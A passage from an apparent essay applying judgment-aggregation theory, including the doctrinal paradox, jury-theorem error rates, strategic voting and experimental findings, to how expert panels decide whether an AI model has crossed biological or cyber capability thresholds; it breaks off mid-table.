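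Theorists call this path dependence. Dietrich and List illustrate it with a government deciding whether to act against a country suspected of having weapons of mass destruction. Most ministers doubt that the weapons exist, most accept the principle that action is justified if and only if they do, and most favor action. If the government votes on the weapons and the principle first, it decides against action. If it votes on the action and the principle first, it concludes that the country has the weapons. Dietrich and List find the second result more disturbing because a decision about what to do has settled a question of fact.

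A safety panel that voted on the verdict first would do something similar. It would record the model's help as insufficient only because it voted on sufficiency last, and anyone who later used that record as a precedent would be relying on a finding that most of the panel disbelieved. I see little reason to use this order for a threshold defined by its conditions. A developer that wants to follow the majority on the verdict would do better to hold a vote on the verdict alone.

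Sometimes nobody chooses the voting order. If a panel treats its past findings as binding, the release schedule determines which questions it votes on first, and so can determine whether the panel clears a model.

Dietrich and List prove exactly when the voting order does not affect the results. If the quotas satisfy their inequality, different orders cannot lead to opposite answers, though one order may answer a question that another leaves open. In the panel of five with a quota of four, taking the conditions first gives "crossed". Taking the verdict first leaves it open, because neither answer has four votes at that point. The results are the same in every order only if the quotas also guarantee that the panel accepts everything that follows from its answers. For thresholds of this kind, if the same quota applies to all answers, only unanimity guarantees this.

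Announcing the order in advance would stop a chair from choosing it after hearing the members' views, but it would not make one order more accurate than another. Alternatively, the panel could let the votes determine the order, adopting the answers with the most support first and skipping any that contradict those already adopted. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) proves that this method, the ranked agenda rule, preserves every unanimous answer. The panel considers those answers first, and they can't conflict, because every member holds all of them and each member's answers are consistent. The rule doesn't help A, B and C, because their three majorities are the same size.

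### The fewest disagreements

Distance-based rules consider every judgment set that obeys the connecting rule and choose the one closest to the members' own. The simplest measure, Hamming distance, counts the questions on which two judgment sets differ. If d(J, Jᵢ) is the distance between a possible result J and member i's judgment set, the panel chooses the J in D, the collection of judgment sets that obey the rule, that minimizes

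d(J, J₁) + d(J, J₂) + … + d(J, Jₙ).

List and Puppe trace the approach to computer scientists' work on merging conflicting beliefs. Applied to rankings of candidates, it is the Kemeny rule, which dates from 1959. For A, B and C the distances are these:

| Possible result | From A | From B | From C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions, crossed | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Extra help only, not crossed | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
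| Sufficiency only, not crossed | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Neither condition, not crossed | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Three sets tie at four disagreements, the same three that sequential voting can produce. The rule excludes only the result that rejects both conditions.

Larger panels can get a definite answer. When majorities accept both conditions but reject "crossed", the rule reverses whichever of these three answers has the narrowest majority. In the panel of seven where three members accept both conditions, two accept only extra help and two accept only sufficiency, each condition passes by five votes to two and "not crossed" wins by four to three. The rule therefore gives "crossed". The resulting set of answers has eight disagreements with the members' votes, compared with ten for the next best sets. If one of the three who accepted both conditions rejects sufficiency instead, that condition passes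 by only four to three. It now has the narrowest majority, so the rule reverses it and gives "not crossed". Unlike the premise-based procedure, the rule doesn't favour either verdict in these conflicts.

The method works less well on small panels. With two conditions, every contradiction on a panel of three or five ends in a tie. On a panel of five, 150 combinations of judgment sets produce a contradiction, and in 120 of them the tied sets include both verdicts. When a contradiction arises on panels of this size, the tie-breaking rule therefore usually decides the verdict, which the distance measure was supposed to do.

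Two of the three tied sets for A, B and C contain "not crossed", but this is a weak reason to clear the model. Those two sets differ on which condition fails, and their number reflects only how many ways there are to fall short. On the cyber panel with the mirrored split, two of the three tied sets contain "crossed" for an equally irrelevant reason. A developer could decide in advance to choose "crossed" whenever a tied set contains it, or to let the chair decide, but it would have to defend that choice on grounds other than the number of tied sets.

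*A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2010) allows a panel to remain undecided. The method starts from each answer's share of the vote and raises it where needed, so that an answer has at least as much support as the weakest of the answers that together imply it. For A, B and C, the two conditions each have a two-thirds share, so the share for "crossed" rises to two-thirds, equal to the share for "not crossed". Each condition also ends in a tie, so the method leaves all three questions undecided. On both versions of the seven-member panel, it gives the same answers as the distance rule. Leaving the questions undecided seems a more honest response to a perfectly balanced conflict than choosing arbitrarily among tied sets, although the developer still needs a default.

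Distance-based rules handle one difficult case well. When A, B and C each reject a different one of three required conditions, the premise-based procedure concludes that the threshold was crossed, though no member thinks it was. That result has six disagreements with the members' judgments in total. Adopting any one member's full set of judgments has only four, so the distance rule gives "not crossed" and ties only on which condition fails.

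A less obvious weakness is that Hamming distance counts questions, so repeating a question can change the result. Suppose A, B and C answer two equivalent questions about each condition and one about the verdict. "Crossed" now has six disagreements and its nearest rivals seven, so the tie disappears and the result is "crossed". If they instead answer two equivalent questions about the verdict and one about each condition, "crossed" has six disagreements and its rivals five, so the result is "not crossed". Weights on the questions could correct for repetition, but somebody would have to choose them.

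Computation is a smaller concern here than in the general theory. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) describes the heavy computation that collective judgments require as a strong shortcoming of the field. A threshold with k conditions has 2ᵏ judgment sets consistent with its rule, or 8 for three conditions, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty. A panel can compare 8 sets by hand, so computation becomes a serious problem only if a developer puts dozens of linked questions on one ballot.

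### What each rule gives up

The results in this table are for A, B and C on the biological threshold with two conditions.

| Rule | Result | What the panel gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Majority on every question | both conditions accepted, "not crossed" | consistency |
| Unanimity for a yes, otherwise no | both conditions rejected, "not crossed" | equal treatment of yes and no; one member can block a finding |
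| More than two-thirds for any answer | every question open | complete answers, and some conclusions that follow from accepted ones |
| Premise-based | both conditions accepted, "crossed" | the majority's verdict, and with three or more conditions sometimes a unanimous one |
| Conclusion-based | "not crossed" | any official answer on the conditions |
| Sequential, verdict first | one condition accepted, "not crossed" | the majority's answer on the other condition; the order decides which |
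| Fewest disagreements | three-way tie | a definite result without a tie-break; independence from how often the ballot repeats a question |

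## Missed crossings and false alarms under each procedure

A panel can be consistent and still be wrong. It may clear a model that has crossed the threshold (a missed crossing) or report a crossing that has not happened (a false alarm). Probability theory can show how often each procedure makes each mistake, provided the conditions are matters of fact rather than interpretation.

The starting point is Condorcet's jury theorem, from the same year as his voting cycles. Suppose an odd number of people, at least three, vote on one yes-or-no question. Each has the same chance p of being right, p is between 50% and 100%, and their errors are independent. Then the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. For n members, that chance is

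M = ∑ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from n.

The theorem covers one question at a time. Extending it to a threshold with several conditions requires applying it to each condition and then working out how the errors affect the verdict.

### Five members and two conditions

Suppose five specialists consider the biological threshold, reduced to extra help and sufficiency, both of which must hold. Each specialist judges each condition correctly with probability 0.7, whether or not the condition holds. Their errors are independent of one another, and an error on one condition doesn't make an error on the other more likely. On a single condition, the majority is right with probability

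M = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

If both conditions hold, the premise-based procedure finds the crossing when the majority is right about each, which has a probability of 0.837² = 0.700. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a member votes "crossed" only if they are right about both conditions, which has a probability of 0.7² = 0.49. The chance that at least three of the five do so is

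10 × 0.49³ × 0.51² + 5 × 0.49⁴ × 0.51 + 0.49⁵ = 0.306 + 0.147 + 0.028 = 0.481.

If only one condition holds, the premise-based procedure gives a false alarm when the majority is right about that condition and wrong about the other, which has probability 0.837 × 0.163 = 0.136. Each member makes this pair of judgments with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Replacing 0.49 with 0.21 and 0.51 with 0.79 in the last formula gives a conclusion-based false alarm rate of 0.066.

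If neither condition holds, the majority must be wrong about both to raise a false alarm, so the premise-based rate is 0.163² = 0.027. A single member is wrong about both with probability 0.09, and the same formula then gives a probability of 0.006 that a majority of members make this error.

| Conditions that hold | Correct verdict | Premise-based says "crossed" | Conclusion-based says "crossed" |
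|---|---|---|---|
| Both | crossed | 70.0% | 48.1% |
| Only one | not crossed | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Neither | not crossed | 2.7% | 0.6% |

The conclusion-based procedure therefore misses more than half of all crossings, while the premise-based procedure misses 30%. But the conclusion-based procedure gives about half as many false alarms when only one condition holds, and fewer still when neither does. Both procedures miss more crossings when a crossing requires a third condition. The premise-based procedure then finds 59% of them, and the conclusion-based procedure finds 22%.

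### How larger panels can do worse

A single specialist would find the crossing 49% of the time, slightly more often than five specialists who vote on the verdict. Adding members makes the vote worse still. These are the chances of finding a crossing when both conditions hold:

| Members | Premise-based, 60% competence | Conclusion-based, 60% | Premise-based, 70% | Conclusion-based, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
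| 1 | 36% | 36% | 49% | 49% |
| 3 | 42% | 30% | 61% | 49% |
| 5 | 47% | 25% | 70% | 48% |
| 11 | 57% | 17% | 85% | 47% |
| 101 | 96% | under 1% | over 99% | 42% |

This is the jury theorem in reverse. If each member is more likely than not to vote "not crossed", enlarging the panel makes that verdict more likely, even when it is wrong. With two conditions, this happens whenever competence is below √0.5, or about 71%, the same limit that governs how often majorities contradict each other.

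List shows that if members are right about each condition more than half the time, the premise-based verdict becomes almost certain to be correct as the panel grows. The conclusion-based verdict does too if at least one condition fails, and it does so faster. But if both conditions hold and members are right about each one between 50% and 71% of the time, the conclusion-based verdict becomes almost certain to be wrong.

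When any one condition is enough, the pattern reverses. To correctly vote "not crossed" on the cyber threshold, a member must correctly reject both zero-day exploits and novel attacks. If the model has neither ability, the panel of five gives a false alarm 30% of the time under the premise-based procedure and 52% under the conclusion-based one. The conclusion-based rate rises to 53% with eleven members and 58% with 101. If the model has exactly one of the abilities, the panel of five misses the crossing 14% of the time under the premise-based procedure and 7% under the conclusion-based one.

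### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A panel can also reach the right verdict while misjudging one or both conditions. Suppose a model gives extra help that is not sufficient. The premise-based panel of five correctly says "not crossed" about 86% of the time, but it is right about both conditions only 70% of the time. In another 14% of cases, it correctly rejects sufficiency but wrongly rejects extra help too. In another 3%, it gets both conditions wrong but still says "not crossed" because it rejects extra help.

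Bovens and Rabinowicz (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, apply this distinction to a university department voting on tenure, where a candidate must be good at both teaching and research. They count a conclusion-based verdict as right for the right reasons only if a majority of members are each right about both questions. For the panel of five, this has a probability of 48%, whichever conditions hold, compared with 70% for the premise-based procedure. The premise-based procedure never does worse on this measure, because whenever a majority is right about both questions, a majority is right about each one.

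In *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, Hartmann and Sprenger (2011) object that this comparison is unfair because it counts every panel without an absolute majority for one judgment set as a failure. They propose adopting the most common judgment set and breaking ties by a fixed order of members. On the panel of five, this method gets both conditions right about 65% of the time. That removes most of the gap, but they still find the premise-based procedure does better.

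Wrong reasons can cause problems even when the verdict is right. In Hartmann and Sprenger's example, an employer is right to reject a job applicant but does so on mistaken grounds, so the applicant can contest the decision. A safety panel might clear a model because it wrongly thinks the model's help was available in 2021, when the true reason is that the help is too weak. If a later model gives a stronger version of the same help, the panel will miss the crossing if it relies on its earlier finding.

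If only the verdict matters, a panel can misjudge a condition and still count as right, and which procedure is more accurate depends on how common crossings are. Let q be the chance that each condition holds, independently of the other. At q = 50%, the premise-based panel of five gives the right verdict 85.0% of the time and the conclusion-based panel 83.6%. The conclusion-based panel is more accurate when q is below about 43%, which means that fewer than about 19% of models have crossed the threshold. This fits Bovens and Rabinowicz's finding that the conclusion-based procedure does better when the panel is small, its members are not very competent and the conditions seldom hold.

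Overall accuracy is a poor measure when crossings are rare. At q = 30%, the two procedures are right 90% and 92% of the time, but a panel that always said "not crossed" would be right 91% of the time.

### How much weight the verdict votes deserve

Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, place the two procedures at opposite ends of a scale. Their rules give the votes on the verdict a weight t and say "crossed" if and only if, for every condition,

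(yes votes − no votes on the condition) + t × (yes votes − no votes on the verdict) > 0.

At t = 0 this is the premise-based procedure. At t = 1 it is the rule that minimises disagreements, with ties counted as "not crossed". As t grows without limit, it becomes the conclusion-based procedure. When two conditions both hold, a large panel finds the crossing only if its members' competence is above

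(√(2t² + 2t + 1) − 1)/(2t).

This gives about 62% at t = 1. The limits at the two ends of the scale are 50% and 71%, so members must be more competent when the verdict votes have more weight.

To see how much any rule could achieve, Hartmann and colleagues compare these rules with an ideal outside official who knows the members' competence and updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose the official initially gives each condition a 50% chance of holding, then reads the five specialists' reports. A three-to-two vote in favour raises that chance to 70%, and a four-to-one vote raises it to 93%. If both conditions pass by three to two, the chance that both hold is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so the official narrowly concludes "not crossed". In every other case, the official agrees with the premise-based procedure.

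The official's calculation uses only the totals for each condition, so it doesn't matter whether the same three members accept both conditions or different members do. If errors are independent, then, Pettit is right that the overlap between majorities is not itself evidence, and the votes on the verdict add no information about the model beyond what the votes on the conditions provide.

A real official would have to guess the members' competence. Hartmann and colleagues find that guessing too high is fairly harmless, because the official then follows the majorities. Guessing too low can produce much worse verdicts, because the official gives too much weight to their own prior opinion.

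### Weighing one error against the other

*The doctrinal paradox*, by Alabert and Farré (2018), compares the procedures using receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, a method from signal detection. Each procedure is a point on a square, with its false alarm rate, F, on the horizontal axis and the share of real crossings it finds, T, on the vertical axis. A perfect procedure is in the top left corner, and random guessing falls on the diagonal from bottom left to top right.

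Alabert and Farré score a procedure by the area of the triangle between its point and the two ends of that diagonal, which is ½(T − F). The score is 0 for guessing and 0.5 for perfection. Since a threshold can fail to be crossed in several ways, they use the worst false alarm rate, which occurs when exactly one condition holds. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. For the panel of five, the scores are:

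- Premise-based: ½(0.700 − 0.136) = 0.282
- Conclusion-based: ½(0.481 − 0.066) = 0.208

The premise-based procedure provably scores higher for every panel with an odd number of members, three or more, and at every competence level between 50% and 100%. Whenever the two procedures disagree, a majority accepts the condition in doubt, and such votes are more likely if that condition holds than if it fails. Counting these cases as "crossed" therefore adds more to T than to F.

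This score treats the two errors as equally bad. To weight them differently, Alabert and Farré give false alarms a weight w and missed crossings a weight 1 − w, and look for the procedure with the lowest weighted error, w × F + (1 − w) × (1 − T). Giving missed crossings more weight increases the advantage of the premise-based procedure when both conditions must hold, but it can make the conclusion-based procedure better when either condition is enough.

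Suppose a developer considers a missed crossing four times as bad as a false alarm, so that the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. On the biological threshold, the premise-based panel of five has a weighted error of 0.8 × 0.300 + 0.2 × 0.136 = 0.267. The other results, with each error rate again taken at its worst, are as follows:

| Threshold | Procedure | Missed crossings | False alarms | Weighted error |
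|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must hold | premise-based | 30.0% | 13.6% | 0.267 |
| Both must hold | conclusion-based | 51.9% | 6.6% | 0.428 |
| Either is enough | premise-based | 13.6% | 30.0% | 0.169 |
| Either is enough | conclusion-based | 6.6% | 51.9% | 0.156 |

The developer should therefore have the panel vote on the conditions for the biological threshold and on the verdict for the cyber one. The harms justify this cautious policy, which the usual arguments about public reasons could not. For the cyber threshold, voting on the verdict is better only if a missed crossing is more than about 3.1 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that ratio, the panel should vote on the conditions for both thresholds.

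The more competent the members are, the more unequal the weights on the two errors must be to change which procedure is best. Figures from Alabert and Farré imply that, with eleven members and two conditions that must both hold, the premise-based procedure remains best until a false alarm is about 2.3 times as bad as a missed crossing at 60% competence, 7 times at 75% and 23 times at 90%. Just beyond those points, the best of their three rules is the path-by-path rule. Its verdict is "crossed" if the members who accept both conditions outnumber those who reject the first and also outnumber those who reject the second. This is algebraically the same as the rule with t = 1. On panels of three or five, it always gives the same result as a vote on the verdict.

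Hartmann and colleagues test such weights with the example of a city deciding whether to build a harbour, which it can't later unbuild. With eleven members, 70% competence and a 70% chance that each condition holds, the premise-based procedure is still best when a wrong approval is 1.5 or 2 times as bad as a wrong refusal. For a capability threshold, a missed crossing is more often the irreversible mistake, since a developer can lift unnecessary safeguards later but can't undo an attack.

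These weights apply to error rates, so they leave out how often each situation arises. Suppose a missed crossing is four times as harmful as a false alarm on the biological threshold, and every model that has not crossed it meets exactly one condition. If 10% of models have crossed, the premise-based panel of five does less expected harm. If 5% have, the conclusion-based panel does less, because there are more opportunities for false alarms and fewer for missed crossings. A developer that sets its weights by harm alone could therefore choose the wrong procedure.

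Alabert and Farré claim to have a complete solution to the doctrinal paradox, in the sense that a group that fixes its weights in advance has a definite way to choose the rule. But the group must also know how competent its members are. Alabert and Farré suggest using past records, such as how often higher courts overturn a judge's decisions. A safety panel would find such records hard to build, because a release that causes no harm doesn't prove that the model lacked the dangerous ability.

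### When the assumptions fail

The example of the five-member panel assumes that members are equally competent and that they recognise a condition that holds as reliably as one that fails. The second assumption may well be false in model testing. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, so specialists who rely on them may tend to underestimate the model. Suppose members are right 60% of the time about a condition that holds and 80% of the time about one that fails. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but when both conditions hold, the premise-based procedure finds only 47% of crossings and the conclusion-based procedure 25%.

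Voting on the conditions separately can work better when members are unequally competent. Suppose two pathogen experts are right about sufficiency 90% of the time and about extra help 60% of the time, two experts on information tools have the opposite strengths, and a generalist is right about each 70% of the time. When both conditions hold, the premise-based procedure finds 81% of crossings and the conclusion-based procedure finds 56%. If only the relevant experts and the generalist vote on each condition, the premise-based procedure finds 88%. Members can't be limited to the condition they judge best when they vote only on the verdict, because each vote combines their judgments on both conditions.

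The model assumes, however, that members can reach a verdict only through the conditions. If experienced specialists could judge directly whether an AI model had crossed the threshold, and were each right 70% of the time, they would detect 84% of crossings by voting on the verdict, compared with 70% by voting on the conditions.

Members' errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, but Bovens and Rabinowicz note that the jury theorem still holds if opinion leaders influence the voters, but not overwhelmingly.

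A member's judgments on the two conditions may also be linked. In the contract case, anyone who thinks there was no contract has to deny that the defendant broke it. Alabert and Farré model such links by making a member's competence on the second question depend on whether they were right about the first. Suppose specialists who are right about extra help are right about sufficiency 80% of the time. If both conditions hold, 56% of members accept both, and a vote of five on the verdict finds 61% of crossings instead of 48%. Because 56% is more than half, larger panels now find more crossings. The overlap between the majorities on the two conditions can also become evidence, so the votes on the verdict are no longer redundant.

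Splitting the threshold into questions badly causes a different kind of error. If the ballot doesn't specify that the same help must meet every condition, the correct answer to every question can be yes even though the model hasn't crossed the threshold. Under the premise-based procedure, more competent members or a larger panel would then make a false alarm more likely. Members who vote on OpenAI's original sentence might notice that no single instance of help meets every condition.

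## Strategic voting and experiments on how people choose a procedure

All these error rates are based on the assumption that members vote as they believe. Under the premise-based procedure, a member who cares only about the verdict can sometimes get the one they want by voting against their belief on a condition.

If A, B and C, who split over the biological threshold, all vote honestly on the conditions, the panel finds that the model has crossed it. B accepts only extra help, so B thinks this finding is wrong. B has already voted against sufficiency, but can also vote dishonestly against extra help.

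| | Extra help | Sufficiency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's vote | yes | yes | |
| B's vote | no (believes yes) | no | |
| C's vote | no | yes | |
| Panel | no, 2–1 | yes, 2–1 | not crossed |

B gets the verdict they wanted, but the panel now has an official finding that the model gives no extra help, which neither A nor B believes. C could have done the same by voting against sufficiency. With the cyber threshold, the members tempted to vote strategically are those who think the model has crossed it. Someone who believes it can develop zero-day exploits but not novel attacks can vote yes on both.

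B doesn't need to know how the others will vote, because rejecting every condition can never make a verdict of "crossed" more likely and sometimes prevents that verdict. The same strategy works without a ballot. If an official reads three written reports and adopts the prevailing view on each condition, B can write a falsely sceptical report.

Under the conclusion-based procedure, B has no such opportunity, because B votes only on the verdict and a false vote could only help the side B disagrees with.

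If everyone who thinks the model hasn't crossed rejects every condition, each condition gets as many yes votes as "crossed" would get in a direct vote. Voting on the conditions and voting directly then always give the same verdict. Dietrich and List prove this in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), both for thresholds that require every condition and for those that require only one.

This removes the accuracy advantage of voting on the conditions. If all five members of the panel with 70% competence vote to get their preferred verdict, the premise-based procedure finds 48% of crossings instead of 70%. A panel's findings on the conditions also become unreliable. If B and C both vote falsely, their three-member panel rejects extra help and sufficiency, although two of its members believe each condition is met.

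### Which rules leave no opening

Dietrich and List distinguish the opportunity to manipulate a rule from the incentive to do so. A member i has an opportunity on a claim φ if the panel's answer on φ differs from i's own and i could make the panel's answer match it by submitting a different judgment set. In symbols, Jᵢ disagrees with F(J₁, …, Jᵢ, …, Jₙ) on φ but agrees with F(J₁, …, Jᵢ*, …, Jₙ) on φ for some Jᵢ*.

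They prove that, for any chosen set of claims, a rule with universal domain gives nobody such an opportunity on those claims if and only if it is independent and monotonic on them. The "if" direction is straightforward, because under independence false answers to other questions don't affect the panel's verdict on φ, and under monotonicity a false answer on φ itself can't bring that verdict closer to the member's view.

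For the other direction, suppose a rule is not independent. Then two sets of ballots can have identical votes on φ but different results on φ. If we change the first set into the second one member at a time, the result on φ flips at some step, even though the member whose ballot changed votes the same way on φ in both. One of the two results contradicts that vote, so a member whose true ballot produces that result could gain by submitting the other ballot. If a rule is independent but not monotonic, someone can gain by voting against their own view of φ.

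The premise-based procedure is independent and monotonic on the conditions, so nobody can bring the panel's answer on a condition closer to their own by voting falsely. They may be able to do so on the verdict, because it depends on votes about other questions. The sequential and distance-based rules can be manipulated for the same reason.

Supermajority rules pass the test if the panel leaves unanswered questions open, but not if it infers the missing answers from its other verdicts. In the earlier panel of seven with a quota of five, each condition passes with exactly five votes, so the panel infers "crossed". A member who accepts only the extra-help condition can prevent this alone by voting against that condition too.

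Dietrich and List show that if the panel also votes on its connecting rule, only a dictatorship removes every opportunity for strategic voting while giving complete and consistent answers and allowing each question to go either way. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved a corresponding result for elections in the 1970s. If the developer has fixed the connecting rule, the panel can still require unanimity for a yes on the biological threshold, or a single yes on the cyber one, without creating opportunities for strategic voting, because both rules are independent and monotonic. But under either rule, one member's honest vote can decide the outcome.

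### Members who care about the reasons

Whether B would lie depends on what B wants. Dietrich and List call members outcome-oriented if they care only whether the panel's verdict matches their own, and reason-oriented if they care only whether the panel's answers on the conditions match theirs. A procedure is strategy-proof if no member prefers the result of a false ballot to that of an honest one. The premise-based procedure is strategy-proof for reason-oriented members but not for outcome-oriented ones. The conclusion-based procedure is strategy-proof for both.

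Most specialists would probably care about both. Suppose B wants the panel to match B's own answers on as many of the three questions as possible. The panel differs from B on sufficiency and the verdict if everyone is honest, and on sufficiency and extra help if B lies about extra help. B is indifferent because there are two mismatches either way, but if B cared even slightly more about the verdict than about extra help, B would do better by lying.

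Supporters of deliberative democracy often expect people who must deliberate together to care about reasons, while economists tend to expect them to care about outcomes. Dietrich and List treat this as an empirical question. Members of a capability panel have grounds to care about both, because the panel's findings on the conditions may guide later decisions and its verdict determines whether a release must wait.

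### Honest aims and private information

These incentives arise when members treat their own judgments as the standard. If members instead treat their judgments as fallible evidence and all want the panel to reach the correct verdict, they may still have reason to vote against their own judgments, even in a single vote on the verdict.

A vote matters only when the other members are evenly split, and such a split is evidence about whether the model has crossed the threshold. Suppose seven specialists vote on the verdict for the biological threshold. Each judges each of the two conditions correctly 70% of the time, each condition has a 50% chance of holding, and the two kinds of error are equally bad. A specialist who accepts only the extra-help condition thinks there is a 21% chance that the model has crossed. But if the other six vote honestly and split three to three, three of them must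 have accepted both conditions, which is much more likely if both hold. Given that split, the chance of a crossing is about 54%, so the specialist should vote "crossed" despite their own assessment.

De Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, compare the two procedures for members who reason like this. They look for equilibria, in which no member could do better by changing only their own voting strategy. They prove that a panel voting on the conditions can achieve anything it could achieve in a symmetric equilibrium by voting on the verdict. For the biological threshold, it does so when members who would have voted "crossed" accept every condition and the others reject every condition.

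Voting on the conditions can also do strictly better than voting on the verdict. In one of de Clippel and Eliaz's examples, three people decide whether at least two of three conditions hold. In a case that arises 40% of the time, the first and third conditions hold, but each person has only a 50% chance of seeing both and otherwise sees just one. Everyone recognises all the other cases. These figures imply that honest votes on the conditions give the wrong verdict 12.5% of the time, while the best symmetric strategy for voting on the verdict is wrong 17.2% of the time.

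In large groups, the advantage almost always becomes small, because strategic voters can make a vote on the verdict nearly certain to be right. The panel of 101 honest members with 70% competence described earlier detects only 42% of crossings. If members who do not accept both conditions instead vote "crossed" at random one time in five, the panel detects about 97%, and its false alarm rate when only one condition holds is under 1%.

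The same strategy works poorly for a panel of five. It would detect 67% of crossings, with a 26% false alarm rate when one condition holds. Honest votes on the conditions do better on both measures. A developer would also struggle to explain why its experts were voting partly at random.

Another approach is to choose a rule under which members do best by voting honestly. Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2014), in *Judgment aggregation in search for the truth*, study which rules make efficient use of all the members' information when they all want correct answers. They find that setting a separate quota for each question is right in only some cases. De Clippel and Eliaz object that whoever sets the quotas must know the members' reliability and the prior probabilities precisely, and must change the quotas whenever these change. A developer that recalculated its voting rule for every new model would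 struggle to claim that it applies a fixed standard.

A badly chosen quota can discourage honest voting. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, show that when people want the same thing but differ in ability, always voting as their own information suggests is rational only if the quota is the best one available.

A unanimity rule can lead members who want the correct verdict to vote against their own judgment. Suppose a panel accepts a single condition only if all five members vote yes. The condition has a 50% chance of holding, and each member judges it correctly 70% of the time. A member who doubts that it holds can affect the result only if the other four vote yes. If those four vote honestly, the probability that the condition holds is then about 93%, even after counting the doubter's own evidence, so the doubter should vote yes. Members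 who instead want the panel's verdict to match their own judgment gain nothing by misreporting it under this rule.

### What people choose when the majorities conflict

Psychologists have also studied the paradox by showing people conflicting votes and asking how to count them. In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007), Bonnefon gave 1,092 people a story about seven company administrators deciding whether to move an employee to a new position. The employee had to meet two criteria. Four administrators judged that the employee met the first and four that the employee met the second, but only two judged that the employee met both.

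Each participant read one of four versions. The position was either much coveted or one that nobody wanted, and the criteria were either compatible (young and trilingual) or rarely found together (young and experienced in managing teams). Participants then rated which procedure they agreed with more. These are the shares who preferred separate votes on the criteria:

| Position | Compatible criteria | Criteria rarely found together |
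|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 35% | 42% |
| Coveted | 50% | 52% |

Separate votes gave the employee the position, so participants liked separate voting more when the position was desirable. Perceived simplicity mattered much more, accounting for about 16% of the variation in their preferences, compared with 1.5% for the desirability of the position and 0.5% for the compatibility of the criteria. Participants generally found a single vote on the whole profile simpler.

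In *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, Bonnefon (2009) tested whether the same person would switch procedures when only the wording changed. In the first experiment, 260 people saw seven experts' opinions on whether an employee was "competent and motivated". Four experts judged the employee competent, four judged the employee motivated, and two judged the employee both. After two unrelated tasks, participants saw the same pattern of votes on whether an employee was "incompetent and unmotivated". For the positive description, 61% adopted the premise-based result, that the description was true, compared with 45% for the negative one.

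A second experiment, with 244 other people, used "or" instead of "and". Only three of the seven experts accepted each quality, but five accepted at least one. Of the participants, 57% followed the majority on the whole description when it was "competent or motivated", and 44% did when it was "incompetent or unmotivated".

Bonnefon suggests that people choose the procedure that avoids the mistake they fear more. They may worry about denying a good employee credit in one case and about condemning one unfairly in the other. Participants whose agreement with the procedures shifted more were more likely to change their decision, but this does not show which change came first. Some may have reached a conclusion about the employee and then endorsed the argument that supported it. Everyone saw the positive wording first, so the order could also have contributed to the shift.

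A safety panel might respond differently to "has the model crossed the threshold?" and "is the model below the threshold?", although the two questions are logically equivalent. This is another reason to fix the procedure before anyone sees the votes.

Bonnefon (2011), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists*, adds that many people who tried out his materials could not apply the premise-based procedure correctly when he asked them to. He also reviews two older lines of research on juries. In 1983, Hastie, Penrod and Pennington found that juries that discussed the facts before the verdict worked more carefully and were more satisfied. In a 1991 experiment, Tatsuya Kameda encouraged some mock juries to combine their opinions before members had committed to a verdict. In those juries, even members who disagreed with the final decision were more satisfied with it.

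The jury studies support discussing the conditions first, but a jury can do that and still vote only on the verdict. Bonnefon's participants judged other people's votes and had no stake in the result, so his experiments can't show how often real panel members would lie as B did.

### Secret ballots, written reasons and appointments

The case for each of these remedies is therefore mostly theoretical. A secret ballot can prevent members from seeing one another's votes before they cast their own. It doesn't stop an outcome-oriented member, who can safely reject every condition without knowing the other votes, but it does help with a member who also cares about the conditions.

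Suppose B thinks that A and C are each as likely to say yes as no to each condition, with every answer independent. B's lie about extra help reverses the panel's finding on that condition half the time, but changes the verdict only one time in eight. The lie is worthwhile only if B cares more than four times as much about the verdict as about the finding on extra help. If B already knows how A and C will vote, it is enough for B to care more about the verdict than about the finding.

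Keeping the votes anonymous after the vote may protect members from an employer who wants a particular answer, but it also lets B avoid explaining their vote. A panel could instead collect all the ballots at once and then record who cast each one.

Requiring written reasons makes it harder to cast a false vote. B would have to argue that the model's help is no better than what 2021 tools offered, perhaps after writing the opposite in a test report. If this leads members to care about their stated reasons, Dietrich and List's result for reason-oriented members favours the remedy. The remedy is weakest when the evidence is borderline, because B could write a plausible argument for either answer.

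No voting procedure can stop members from voting against their own beliefs for financial gain, but appointment rules can address this problem. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company's owner who believes that carbon emissions cause global warming but wants the group to deny it, because accepting it would raise the company's taxes. Similarly, a specialist whose pay depends on a model's release could believe that the model has crossed the threshold and still vote "not crossed". Even a dictatorship is not strategy-proof against such motives, because the dictator may announce a finding they don't believe. Rules against financial conflicts of interest are therefore just as important when one official makes the determination.

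A developer could also appoint people whose ballots are likely to fall in order from strictest to least strict. If their ballots always follow such an order, they cannot manipulate the result when every question is decided by majority vote. However, choosing people this way could narrow the range of expertise.

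## Confidence, abstention and the phrase "cannot rule out"

A specialist who has read a model's test results usually ends up with a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and has to round it to a yes or no. This rounding can make a panel contradict itself even when its members agree about everything.

Suppose five specialists consider the biological threshold, simplified to two conditions, extra help and sufficiency. All five give each condition a probability of 0.7 and treat the two as independent, so they put the chance that both hold at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The panel then votes on whether each claim is more likely than not.

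| | Extra help | Sufficiency | Crossed? |
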